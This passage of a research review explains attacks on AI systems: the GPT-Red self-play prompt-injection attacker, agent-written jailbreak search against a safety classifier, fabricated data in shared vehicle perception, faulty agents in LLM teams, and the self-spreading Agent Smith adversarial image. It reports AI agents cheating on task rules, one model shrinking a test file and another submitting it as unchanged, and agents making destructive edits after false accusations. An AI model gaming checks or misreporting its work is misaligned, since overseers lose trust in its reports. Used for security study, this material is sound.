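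Each round of training starts with a task for the defender, such as answering a question from a set of files, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red writes a first attack and saves it in a file. The training software puts that text in the permitted place, runs the defender, and shows GPT-Red the results. These often include the probabilities the defender gave to each token, which an outside attacker may not get. GPT-Red edits the file and tries again until it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time, and only the final version counts.

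In a separate test, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when its attempts built on earlier feedback than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The gap widened as the number of queries grew.

Next comes the validity check. Left alone, an attacker in training will find ways to cheat, for example by editing a part of the conversation that no outsider could reach. A mixture of ordinary code and language models checks the final attack against the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing. If it passes, the software inserts it, lets the defender finish its task, and scores the two models separately. In simplified form, the rewards for a typical injection are

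$$R_{\text{attacker}} = v \cdot h, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = (1-h)\cdot c$$

where $v$ is 1 if the attack is valid, $h$ is 1 if the harmful goal was reached, and $c$ is 1 if the defender completed the user's task. If the attack fails but the defender abandons the task, neither model earns anything. A defender therefore can't win by refusing everything.

Reinforcement learning then updates both models, and the next round begins. This is self-play, in which a program improves by competing against an opponent that is also learning. In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist one approach and recovered when the attacker found another.

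When trained against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many. In an early run against nine fixed defenders, the researchers tested transfer directly by taking the attacks that had worked on one defender and trying them on the other eight. They did not always work. The attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses, so its ability to find attacks was more reusable than the attacks themselves.

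The final version started from GPT-5.5 and took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent production models.

### GPT-Red's results

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's internal copy of Dziemian's competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that introduced the system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

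Some of the advantage came from repeated queries. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote an attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query. GPT-Red, which had also trained for the task, did better still. The human contestants chose which scenarios to attack and didn't know which model they were facing, so their results don't show what an expert could do with the same tools and time. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would never try.

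GPT-Red also tried to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

For a test outside the training software, OpenAI pointed GPT-Red at an agent that runs a vending machine in its office and talks to customers over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Strictly speaking, the attack transferred from the simulation to the real agent, but this was an easy case because the simulation closely copied the real system.

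The researchers also saved attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them, unchanged, on GPT models held out of that training. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, up to nearly twice as often. All of these models came from the same company, so the result fits Hofer's finding that fixed attacks carry over best within a family.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists them far better. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded in the competition scenarios. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, while this figure is an average over attempts, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the improvement. For direct injections, where the attack is in a message to the model rather than in something it looks up, OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

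GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low failure rate against GPT-Red is expected, and another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. Tests on attacks and types of task that Wallace and colleagues kept out of training are more informative. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Scoring errors made a perfect result impossible, but failure rates of 11% to just under 50% are still far above the 0.05% against GPT-Red.

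OpenAI built the attacker, the defenders and the copy of the competition, and also measured the results. It keeps GPT-Red internal because the model is good at attacking, which makes the exact figures hard for anyone else to check. Hofer and colleagues provide independent support for the general idea. They found that a language model with query access can outperform fixed strings against GPT-5, although it succeeded in under 5% of attempts. Their attacker had no special training and their tasks were different, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the 84% figure.

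### AI agents that write attack algorithms

GPT-Red writes attacks, while the agents described in *Claudini* (2026) write programs that search for them. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a fixed computing budget and the code and results of more than 30 existing methods, most of them derived from GCG. The agent proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it and checked the score, then repeated the process for about 100 rounds without human involvement.

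One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether messages are safe. With the best new method, 80% of 40 harmful requests about weapons and similar dangers got past the model, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The agent had developed the new method using a single request that was not among the 40.

A second experiment tested whether an attack method would carry over to other models. The agent developed its algorithm on three small models, using the artificial task of making them output random strings of tokens. The researchers then ran the finished algorithm against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had hardened against prompt injection. The algorithm succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best existing method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The goal was only to make the model output one particular word, which is much easier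 than steering an agent through a series of actions.

The algorithm carried over here, but it needed full access to Meta-SecAlign's parameters and searched for a new string for each test, so this is not transfer either.

The agents mostly recombined known ideas and adjusted settings. Without the library of earlier methods, Opus 4.6 did far worse, ending with a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12 on the random-string task. The agents also sometimes cheated. After running out of real improvements, Claude made its strings longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points, which improved its training score but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 put the string the model was supposed to output directly into the input, which was long enough to hold it.

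An attacker still can't run these algorithms directly on a commercial model. They would have to search on an open model and hope that the string transfers. A better search doesn't guarantee transfer, since the suffixes of Zou and colleagues became less transferable in the second half of the search, while the program was still refining them for the source models.

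## When does one model's wrong decision cause errors in others?

In a cascade, the adversarial example has to fool only the first model, whose wrong output then causes errors in others. How far the errors spread depends on how many models take each output as input, and on how often a wrong input causes another error.

### How many errors follow from one

Suppose that each output feeds $b$ models, and that each of these errs with probability $q$ when the output is wrong. One wrong output then causes $bq$ further errors on average, and each of those causes another $bq$. The expected number of errors at depth $d$ is

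$$N_d = (bq)^d$$

With $b = 3$ and $q = 0.2$, $bq$ is 0.6, so the original error causes on average 0.6 errors one step away, 0.36 two steps away and 0.08 five steps away. Even if the chain of models never ended, the expected total would be 1.5 further errors. If $q$ is 0.5 instead, $bq$ is 1.5, and the expected number of errors grows to 7.6 five steps away and 58 ten steps away.

These are averages. If the models err independently, about 24% of cascades with $b = 3$ and $q = 0.5$ die out, often because all three of the first readers decide correctly. Increasing $b$ can also push a system over the threshold. At $q = 0.2$, going from three readers per output to six raises $bq$ from 0.6 to 1.2, so cascades grow on average instead of shrinking.

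Even when the value is below 1, an error can reach the end of a short chain. If each model feeds only one other and $q$ is 0.9, the error reaches the fifth model 59% of the time. The formula also assumes that each model reads only one wrong output and that errors never loop back. The epidemic equations in the next section cover repeated contact.

Counting errors doesn't measure how severe they are. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a chain in which each agent builds on a slightly wrong result until the final output is nonsensical or dangerous. Errors don't have to grow this way, and *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a way to check whether they do. The method scores how much false content each agent in a chain produces and divides each score by the previous agent's. A ratio below 1 means the error is shrinking.

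The time a cascade takes depends on two things at each step: how long the system needs to process its input, and how often it updates. If system $i$ processes for $p_i$ seconds and reads new input every $u_i$ seconds, an output that arrives at a random moment waits $u_i/2$ on average. An error therefore passes through $d$ systems in about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(p_i + \frac{u_i}{2}\right)$$

If five systems in a chain each take 0.05 seconds to process an input and update every 0.1 seconds, an error passes through all five in half a second on average. If one of them updates only once a day, the average rises to about 12 hours. A person who needs a minute to check a doubtful result has time to stop the error only in the second case.

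### What a vote buys

A designer might try to contain wrong decisions by asking three models and taking the majority answer. Suppose the attacker crafted an example on one of the three, which it fools for certain, and that it fools each of the others independently with probability 0.6. The majority is wrong unless both of the others resist:

$$1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$$

So the vote is wrong 84% of the time. That is better than relying on the source model, which is always wrong here, but worse than relying on either of the others alone, though the designer usually can't tell which model the attacker has used. Adding two more models of the same kind lowers the figure only to 82%. The vote is wrong much less often when transfer is rare. If the example fools each of the other two models 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 19% of the time.

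The designer could also require all three models to agree before the system acts. With a transfer probability of 0.6, all three are wrong together 36% of the time, and otherwise their disagreement raises an alarm. But the system would also stop whenever the models disagree about an ordinary input.

However, models tend to share errors, as explained in an earlier section. The table gives the chance that the system acts on a wrong answer, assuming all the fooled models give the same one.

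| Rule | Other two models fooled independently | Other two models always fooled together |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 84% | 60% |
| All three must agree | 36% | 60% |

Shared errors therefore help the majority vote but badly weaken the stricter rule. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) proves a general version of this. Errors that coincide are better when a single error is enough to cause a failure, and independent errors are better when a failure takes several.

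Errors also coincided when copies of a language model tried to infer what their teammates were doing in cooperative tasks. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11% of the time, but the chance that all three observers were wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

More voters can't remove the shared part. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the failure rate of a majority vote among $N$ models as

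$$E(N) = \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,M_N(\varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the chance that one model fails, not a perturbation budget. ρ is the probability that a common cause decides all the votes, and $M_N$ is the failure rate of a vote among independent models. If ε is 10% and ρ is 30%, a vote among three models fails 5% of the time, and adding more models cannot bring this below 3%.

### Vehicles that share what they detect

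Self-driving cars can share sensor data, so that a car can detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. False data from one car can then affect all the cars that receive it.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with software that detects vehicles using lidar, a laser scanner. Each car's network turns its scan into a feature map, a grid of numbers describing the surroundings, and sends it to the other cars. The receiving network combines the maps and marks where it detects vehicles. The researchers simulated the scans from logs of real drives and let one car change each value in its map by at most 0.1. Random changes of that size had no effect. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the software misses vehicles or detects ones that aren't there.

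| Cars, including the attacker | No attack | One attacker | One attacker, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

The attack gets weaker as more honest cars contribute, because the network averages the maps and the attacker's map then counts for less. Taking the median instead of the average, as in the last column, further reduces the influence of extreme values, but it lowers the score by up to three points when nobody is attacking. The attack gets stronger with more attackers. With four cars, two attackers who coordinate reduce the score to 28, and three reduce it to 12.

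These attackers knew the network's parameters. When Tu and colleagues crafted the changes on a separately trained network of the same design, the score with two cars fell by less than one point. The attack worked better when they trained that network to imitate messages intercepted from the target, but the score stayed above 70. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on a classifier's internal layers hardly transfer.

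In that experiment, the altered message still had to fool the receiving network. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, also included a system in which cars share only their final detections, so one car can pass a false detection directly to others. They tried to make a fake vehicle appear in 300 simulated scenarios and a real one disappear in another 300. Each scenario had three to five cars, including the attacker's.

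| What the cars share | Fake vehicle appears | Real vehicle disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Final detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The last row shows when redundancy works. If cars share final detections, the attacker can simply add a false one to the list, and the receiving car accepts it. But leaving a real vehicle off the list achieves almost nothing, because any honest car that detects it will report it. With raw points or feature maps, the attacker can send data that changes how the receiving network interprets the honest cars' data as well. (The test for a fake vehicle was lenient, since any overlap between a detection and the intended location counted as a success.)

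A lidar completes a scan about every 100 milliseconds, and false data that arrives late is useless. The attack on feature maps took 89 milliseconds on average, and Zhang and colleagues prepared it from the previous scan so it would be ready for the next one.

They also recorded data from three cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and used it to emulate attacks on Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, a fake vehicle appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds and made Apollo stop during a right turn. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle for 45 frames while the victim was merging. The attack failed in the last five frames, but by then it was too late and Apollo reported a collision. No real car crashed. Unlike most studies of adversarial examples, they followed the error through to a driving decision.

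To catch such attacks, Zhang and colleagues had each car share a simple map of free and occupied areas. The system raises an alarm if it detects a vehicle in an area that an honest car marked as free. They report that this detected 91.5% of attacks, with false alarms in 3% of cases, although their results for individual attacks on the simulated data are lower, at 81% to 84%. In the recorded scenarios, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. The check works only if at least one honest car can see the area, and it doesn't always reveal which car is sending false data.

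Attackers have since adapted. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that shifts the positions of detected objects while evading anomaly detection, and a new defence that checks individual objects. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes another defence, in which a car combines data from random subsets of its neighbours and compares the results with what its own sensors detect.

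### Trading programs that read the same prices

Many trading programs get their prices from a broker. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if an attacker or the broker slightly altered those prices. They trained three neural networks of different designs to predict, from 25 minutes of prices, whether a stock would rise or fall in the next five minutes. The networks were right about two thirds of the time, which is good enough to trade on.

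An attacker can't craft a perturbation for prices that don't exist yet. Nehemya and colleagues therefore searched for one perturbation that would work on any stretch of data for a given stock, as Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had done for images. They used 120 samples from three trading days in January 2018 and tested the result on the following six weeks. The perturbation changed prices by about 0.02%, or roughly four cents on a $141 stock, and made the networks predict a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although the stock rose in only half the samples. Random changes of the same size moved the rate of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. The perturbation was least effective during a February week when the market fell sharply.

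Perturbations computed on one of the three networks made the other two predict a rise 93% to 95% of the time. The researchers suspect the rate was this high because all three networks used the same code to convert prices into inputs. An attack would therefore probably transfer less often to firms that wrote their own code, though the measured rate may be realistic for traders who use the same open-source program.

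Up to this point, the same false data fools each program directly, which is reuse rather than a cascade. A cascade would start if the programs' purchases moved the real price and other programs, which had accurate data, reacted to the change. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that this could happen, but they did not simulate a market or place any orders, so their experiment gives no estimate of $q$ for that step.

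Training a network on perturbed data lowered the attack's success from over 90% to around 70% but also lowered the network's accuracy to just under 60%. A trader could instead compare prices from several brokers and discard any that don't match. This costs money, and honest brokers' data can also differ slightly because of errors and timing, which matters to a trader who works in fractions of a second.

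### Two market shocks

Markets have already had cascades of automated decisions, including the flash crash of May 2010 and the fall in prices after a false news report in April 2013. Neither involved an adversarial example, but detailed timelines of both show how fast such a reaction can spread and what stopped it.

On 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought these contracts for about nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the traders mostly passed contracts back and forth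 because there were too few other buyers.

In this feedback loop, the seller's program used trading volume to measure how much more the market could absorb, but much of that volume was a reaction to the program's own selling. At a rate of 9% of volume, such a loop can sustain itself only if each contract sold leads to more than 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. Programs that keep reselling the same contracts to one another increase the amount of trading that follows each sale.

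At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safety system paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, which suggests that other traders' reactions had caused much of the final drop. A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, also show the rebound starting then.

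The regulator soon extended the idea to individual shares. Under rules described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges must halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

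On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The tweet appeared at 1:08 p.m., according to the Press Herald, and share prices fell for two minutes. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. Oil prices and government bond yields also moved.

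The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* attributes the selling to software that scans headlines and trades on them. That would explain the speed, but people were also reading Twitter, and nobody has shown how much of the selling was automatic. The attackers didn't need an adversarial example, because any programs that read the tweet interpreted it correctly and relied on a normally reliable source.

A market-wide fall of 1% is far too small to trigger a 10% limit on individual shares. Better information ended this fall. The White House and the Associated Press denied the report, and the Associated Press (2013) dates its written statement to 1:12 p.m. If that time and the fall's reported length of two minutes are both right, prices had stopped falling shortly before the statement, perhaps because traders had noticed earlier denials or seen that no other news agency was reporting an attack. In 2010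 there was no false report to correct, and a pause was enough to break the loop.

### Agent teams with a faulty member

In a team of language-model agents, the agents read one another's messages. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six team designs on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. Without the other agents knowing, they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its role so that it would introduce subtle errors or by having a program insert errors into its messages.

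Teams in which agents pass work down a line lost 23.7% of their performance on average. Teams of equals that all talk to one another lost 10.5%, and teams with a supervising agent lost 5.5%. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. A single wrong line can break a program, whereas a slightly wrong word in a translation usually does little harm. In a few cases, inserted errors improved the result, especially in a team built around debate. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the tests covered only two designs for each type of team.

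A supervisor helps only if it is not the faulty agent. In Huang's supervised teams, the faulty agent was always a debater or problem solver whose work went to a judge or critic. In *From Spark to Fire*, Yizhe Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested errors that started with the supervisor and errors that started with a worker, using two frameworks for building supervised teams. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the error started with the supervisor, but 10% in one and 16% in the other when it started with a worker.

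Xie and colleagues also built teams of agents in six frameworks and planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams that included reviewers. Separately, they fitted a mathematical model to the spread of an error through four team structures. In the fitted model, agents dropped an error they had accepted at a rate of at most 2.5% per round.

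This is close to a worst case, because agents are trained to follow their instructions and a reviewer can't easily tell that a plausible notice is out of date. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result no more than 12% of the time in all but one of the settings they report. Presenting the claim more persuasively raised this to at least 77% in five of the six frameworks. The probability $q$ for a given team therefore depends on where the error enters and how believable it looks.

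They also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step two, four or six, the team of agents had already accumulated 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of wrong material, respectively. But this measure counts only material from before the correction, so it has to rise with delay. It shows that a late correction leaves more to clean up, but not that agents are less likely to accept it.

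Central checking also reduced errors in a larger comparison. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations with the same tools and computing budget. Errors in the record of the agents' work multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately, and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator who checked their work. The members who worked separately exchanged no messages, so they couldn't have misled one another. Their errors multiplied more because nothing caught their mistakes before the final output.

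Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added another agent to review every message. In the best case, this recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. Reviewers probably did better there than in Xie's experiment because a reviewer can find a bug by reading the code, while checking whether a notice is out of date requires outside information.

More capable models may not stop errors from spreading. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that teams of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models give more persuasive reasons, so other models are more likely to defer to them. The finding needs independent confirmation because this is a position paper, but Beaumaster and Schrater's measurements of shared errors are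 consistent with it.

Current agents can also damage correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused agents of making a mistake. When the accusation appeared among the project's files, the agents accepted it and made a destructive change in 39.7% of runs. If each such change reached three more agents, and each of them made a destructive change at the same rate, $bq$ would be about 1.2, just above the threshold at which cascades grow.

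A test case in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) follows a false report from one model to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro cut a file of 15 tests for student code down to four, then told its team that it could not modify the tests. Other models then took over the session without being told that a different model had written the earlier messages. One of them dismissed an accurate earlier report and handed in the shortened file as unchanged. The original file was no longer in the workspace, so the model could not compare the two.

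## How fast could an adversarial image spread among interacting agents?

The cascade formula assumes that each model passes on a wrong output once. An agent that keeps an image in memory can send it repeatedly, so equations for infectious disease describe the spread better. *Agent Smith* derives such an equation and tests it on simulated agents.

### How the image gets from one agent to the next

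Each agent in the simulation is a vision-language model with a character to play, an album of ten images and a record of its last three exchanges. In every round, the software randomly pairs each questioner with an answerer, after splitting the agents at random into the two roles. The questioner writes a short plan for the chat, and a retrieval module picks the image in its album that best matches the plan. The questioner then sends the image with a question about it. The answerer replies without sending an image back, and adds the questioner's image to its own album, which drops its oldest image if it is full.

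An adversarial image must meet three conditions to take over such a population. The retrieval module must select it over everything else in the album, whatever the plan. The questioner must respond to it with the attacker's text instead of an ordinary question, whatever its chat history. The answerer must also reply with the attacker's text.

The researchers turned these conditions into a single loss with one term for each:

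$$L = L_R + \tfrac{1}{2}L_Q + \tfrac{1}{2}L_A$$

$L_R$ falls as the image gets more similar to the agents' plans, as measured by the retrieval module's CLIP encoder. $L_Q$ and $L_A$ fall as the model becomes more likely to produce the attacker's text as a question and as an answer, respectively. To get realistic plans and chat histories, the researchers ran 64 agents for 32 rounds without an attack, then crafted the image on 512 of the resulting 1,024 chats. They used the momentum method. In one test, 80% of agents gave the attacker's text in round 16 when the image was made with momentum, compared with 33% when it was made with plain iteration.

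The attacker needs white-box access to both the model and the retrieval encoder, but has to put the image in only one agent's album.

Only the first condition makes the image spread. If an image meets it but fails the other two, agents will keep passing it along while chatting normally.

### The spread equation

Call an agent a carrier if the image is in its album, and let $c$ be the share of agents that are carriers. There are $N/2$ chats in a round. In each, the questioner is a carrier with probability $c$ and the answerer is not yet one with probability $1-c$. If such a chat passes the image on with probability β, the round creates $N\beta c(1-c)/2$ new carriers on average. Each existing carrier also loses the image with probability γ, for example because newer images push it out. Dividing by $N$ gives the change in the share from one round to the next:

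$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta c_t(1-c_t)}{2} - \gamma c_t$$

Treating time as continuous turns this into a differential equation that has an exact solution:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

While carriers are rare, $1-c$ is close to 1, so their share grows at a rate of about $\beta/2 - \gamma$. β is halved because a carrier is the questioner in only half of its chats. The image spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise, so defenders can aim to keep β at or below 2γ.

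Above the threshold, growth slows as carriers increasingly chat with other carriers. It stops when new infections and recoveries balance, at

$$c_\infty = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

This long-run share doesn't depend on how many agents the attacker started with. The starting share $c_0$ affects only the time $T$ that the image needs to reach a given share $c_T$:

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\,\ln\left(\frac{c_T}{c_0}\cdot\frac{c_\infty - c_0}{c_\infty - c_T}\right)$$

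With one initial carrier, $c_0$ is $1/N$, so the time grows with the logarithm of the population.

### Half of a million agents

Take one million agents, one initial carrier and a perfect image that always spreads and never disappears, so that β = 1 and γ = 0. The time until half the agents are carriers is

$$T = 2\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}\times 0.5} = 2\ln 10^6 \approx 28$$

For a less effective image with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the long-run share is 2/3 and the time is

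$$T = 5\ln\frac{0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{10^{-6}\times \tfrac{1}{6}} = 5\ln(2\times 10^6) \approx 73$$

The round-by-round version gives longer times than the continuous equation. With the perfect image, half the carriers are questioners in any round and each creates one new carrier, so the number of carriers at first grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. In the continuous equation, new carriers can pass the image on before the round ends, which raises the factor to $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

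| | β = 1, γ = 0 | β = 0.6, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth per round | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Rounds to half the agents, continuous equation | 28 | 73 |
| Rounds to half the agents, round by round | 34 | 79 |
| Long-run share of carriers | 100% | 67% |

The round-by-round calculation predicts that the perfect image will be in only 8% of albums after 28 rounds. It fits the simulation, where all the chats in a round happen at once. The continuous calculation is better for agents that can chat at any time.

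Both versions describe averages, but chance can affect the spread when only one agent carries the image at first. If that agent is the answerer for several rounds in a row, the spread is delayed. If agents can lose the image, it may also disappear before it spreads widely. This happens to about a quarter of images that start in one album when β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, assuming that agents infect others and recover independently.

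Having more agents offers little protection. Going from a million agents to a billion adds 14 rounds to the perfect image's spread in the continuous equation and 17 in the round-by-round version.

### Checking the million-agent result

*Agent Smith* is best known for a figure in which the infection reaches almost all of one million agents after 27 to 31 rounds. The caption says the attacker feeds the image to one randomly selected agent, but the methods text says the researchers put it in the albums of 1,024 agents to reduce computation.

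The reported results are consistent with the methods text. Starting from one carrier, even a perfect image would on average have reached only 24% of the agents after 31 rounds and would need 39 rounds to reach 95%. Starting from 1,024 carriers among 1,048,576 agents (the exact size of the largest run), the round-by-round equation predicts 96.3% after 22 rounds, and the researchers measured 96.2%.

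The attacker used a single image, as the paper's title says, but started with 1,024 infected agents. With a perfect image, growing from one carrier to 1,024 would take about 17 more rounds. This doesn't undermine the main claim, because the image also spread from one album in the smaller runs. But nobody has shown the whole process in a population of a million, including the early rounds, when the image is most likely to die out.

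The close match also suggests that β was nearly 1 and γ had almost no effect. The million-agent run therefore tests the arithmetic well for an image that agents almost always pass on and rarely forget, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they often fail to pass the image on or quickly forget it.

### Results with 256 agents

The researchers ran most of their tests with 256 agents and one initial carrier. They counted an agent as infected only if its question or answer matched the attacker's text exactly. The table gives the share of agents infected at least once. In the "varied" chats, the instructions encouraged agents to play their characters, which made the conversations longer and less predictable.

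| Perturbation | Chats | By round 8 | By round 16 | By round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border 6 pixels wide | Simple | 23.1% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Border 6 pixels wide | Varied | 16.7% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| Whole image, ε = 8/255 | Simple | 23.1% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Whole image, ε = 8/255 | Varied | 17.1% | 89.3% | 99.5% |

The figures for simple chats are identical for both kinds of image, probably because almost every attempt to pass the image on succeeded and the runs used the same random pairings. If so, they don't show how much the results would vary with different pairings.

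An attacker who instead jailbreaks one agent per round would reach an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds. The researchers also tried writing instructions into an ordinary picture and planting a text prompt in an agent's chat history. Neither infected any agents, but these were simple handwritten attempts, so they don't show how well the self-replicating text in *AgentWorm* (2026) and other work can spread.

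Album size affects how quickly agents lose the image. With ε = 16/255 and albums of ten, 90% of agents were giving the attacker's text in round 16. With albums of two, the share was 53% in that round and didn't reach 90% until round 23. Very large albums can also slow the spread a little, because the retrieval module has more images to choose from. Varying the chat history from 3 to 15 exchanges had no consistent effect. Two tests with the same settings differed by five percentage points in round 16, so small differences in these results mean little.

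The album tests also show a weakness in the equation. An agent receives a new image in half of the rounds, so it replaces both images in an album of two in about four rounds, which makes γ roughly 0.25. Even with β = 1, the equation would then cap the share of carriers at 50%, but the actual share passed 90%. This is probably because most images an agent receives late in an outbreak are fresh copies of the adversarial one. Carriers therefore lose the image less often as it spreads, whereas the equation keeps γ constant. This doesn't affect the threshold, which depends on the early rounds, when copies are rare.

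With albums of ten, an agent keeps an image for about 20 rounds, and most runs had infected nearly everyone by then.

### When the image failed

Some attacks failed in varied chats when the budget was below 8/255 or the border was narrower than six pixels. The researchers examined three failures with a four-pixel border. The infection spread very slowly in one, grew and then suddenly dropped in another, and stayed low throughout in the third.

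In all three cases, carriers kept retrieving the image and sending it on, so β remained high, but the second and third conditions failed. As the conversations moved on, agents were in situations the image had not been crafted for, and their replies no longer matched the attacker's text. Some replies were still harmful, with a few words changed or an irrelevant sentence added. The exact-match rule therefore underestimates the harm, and a low infection rate doesn't mean the image has stopped spreading.

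Real systems often compress or resize images when storing them. To simulate this, the researchers randomly resized, flipped or JPEG-compressed images as they passed between agents. They also applied these changes while crafting the adversarial image, and raised the budget to 32/255 or to a 16-pixel border. The infection still reached about 90% of agents, though the share then fluctuated from round to round. However, the 32/255 budget is twice the usual limit for photographs, and the attacker knew in advance which changes to expect.

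### Populations with different models

In one test, half of the 256 agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model. By the end, the image had infected almost all the agents of both kinds. But the researchers had crafted it on both models, so the test was equivalent to trying an ensemble attack on its own source models. It shows that one image can work on two known models at once, but doesn't show that the image would transfer to a third.

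The spread equation shows what poor transfer would do. Suppose that only a share $s$ of agents use a retrieval encoder that the image fools. The other agents may store the image but never send it. Among the vulnerable agents, the share of carriers $u$ then follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{s\beta u(1-u)}{2} - \gamma u$$

and the threshold becomes $s\beta > 2\gamma$. If half the agents are vulnerable, a perfect image spreads at half its usual rate. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the image dies out unless more than a third of the agents are vulnerable.

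The spread depends mainly on the retrieval encoder rather than the model that writes the text. Agents from many companies could therefore pass the image on if their memory systems used the same public encoder, even if the image made only some of them misbehave. In *Agent Smith*, every agent used CLIP for retrieval.

### Repeats on other models

Two later groups repeated the attack to test defences. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents. Without a defence, an image with ε = 16/255 had infected 96% of them by round 24 and all of them by round 32. The exact figures are unreliable, because Wu and colleagues also report that 61% of agents were infected during round 16 but that only 44% had ever been infected by then. They note that their tests, like the original ones, cover a single environment.

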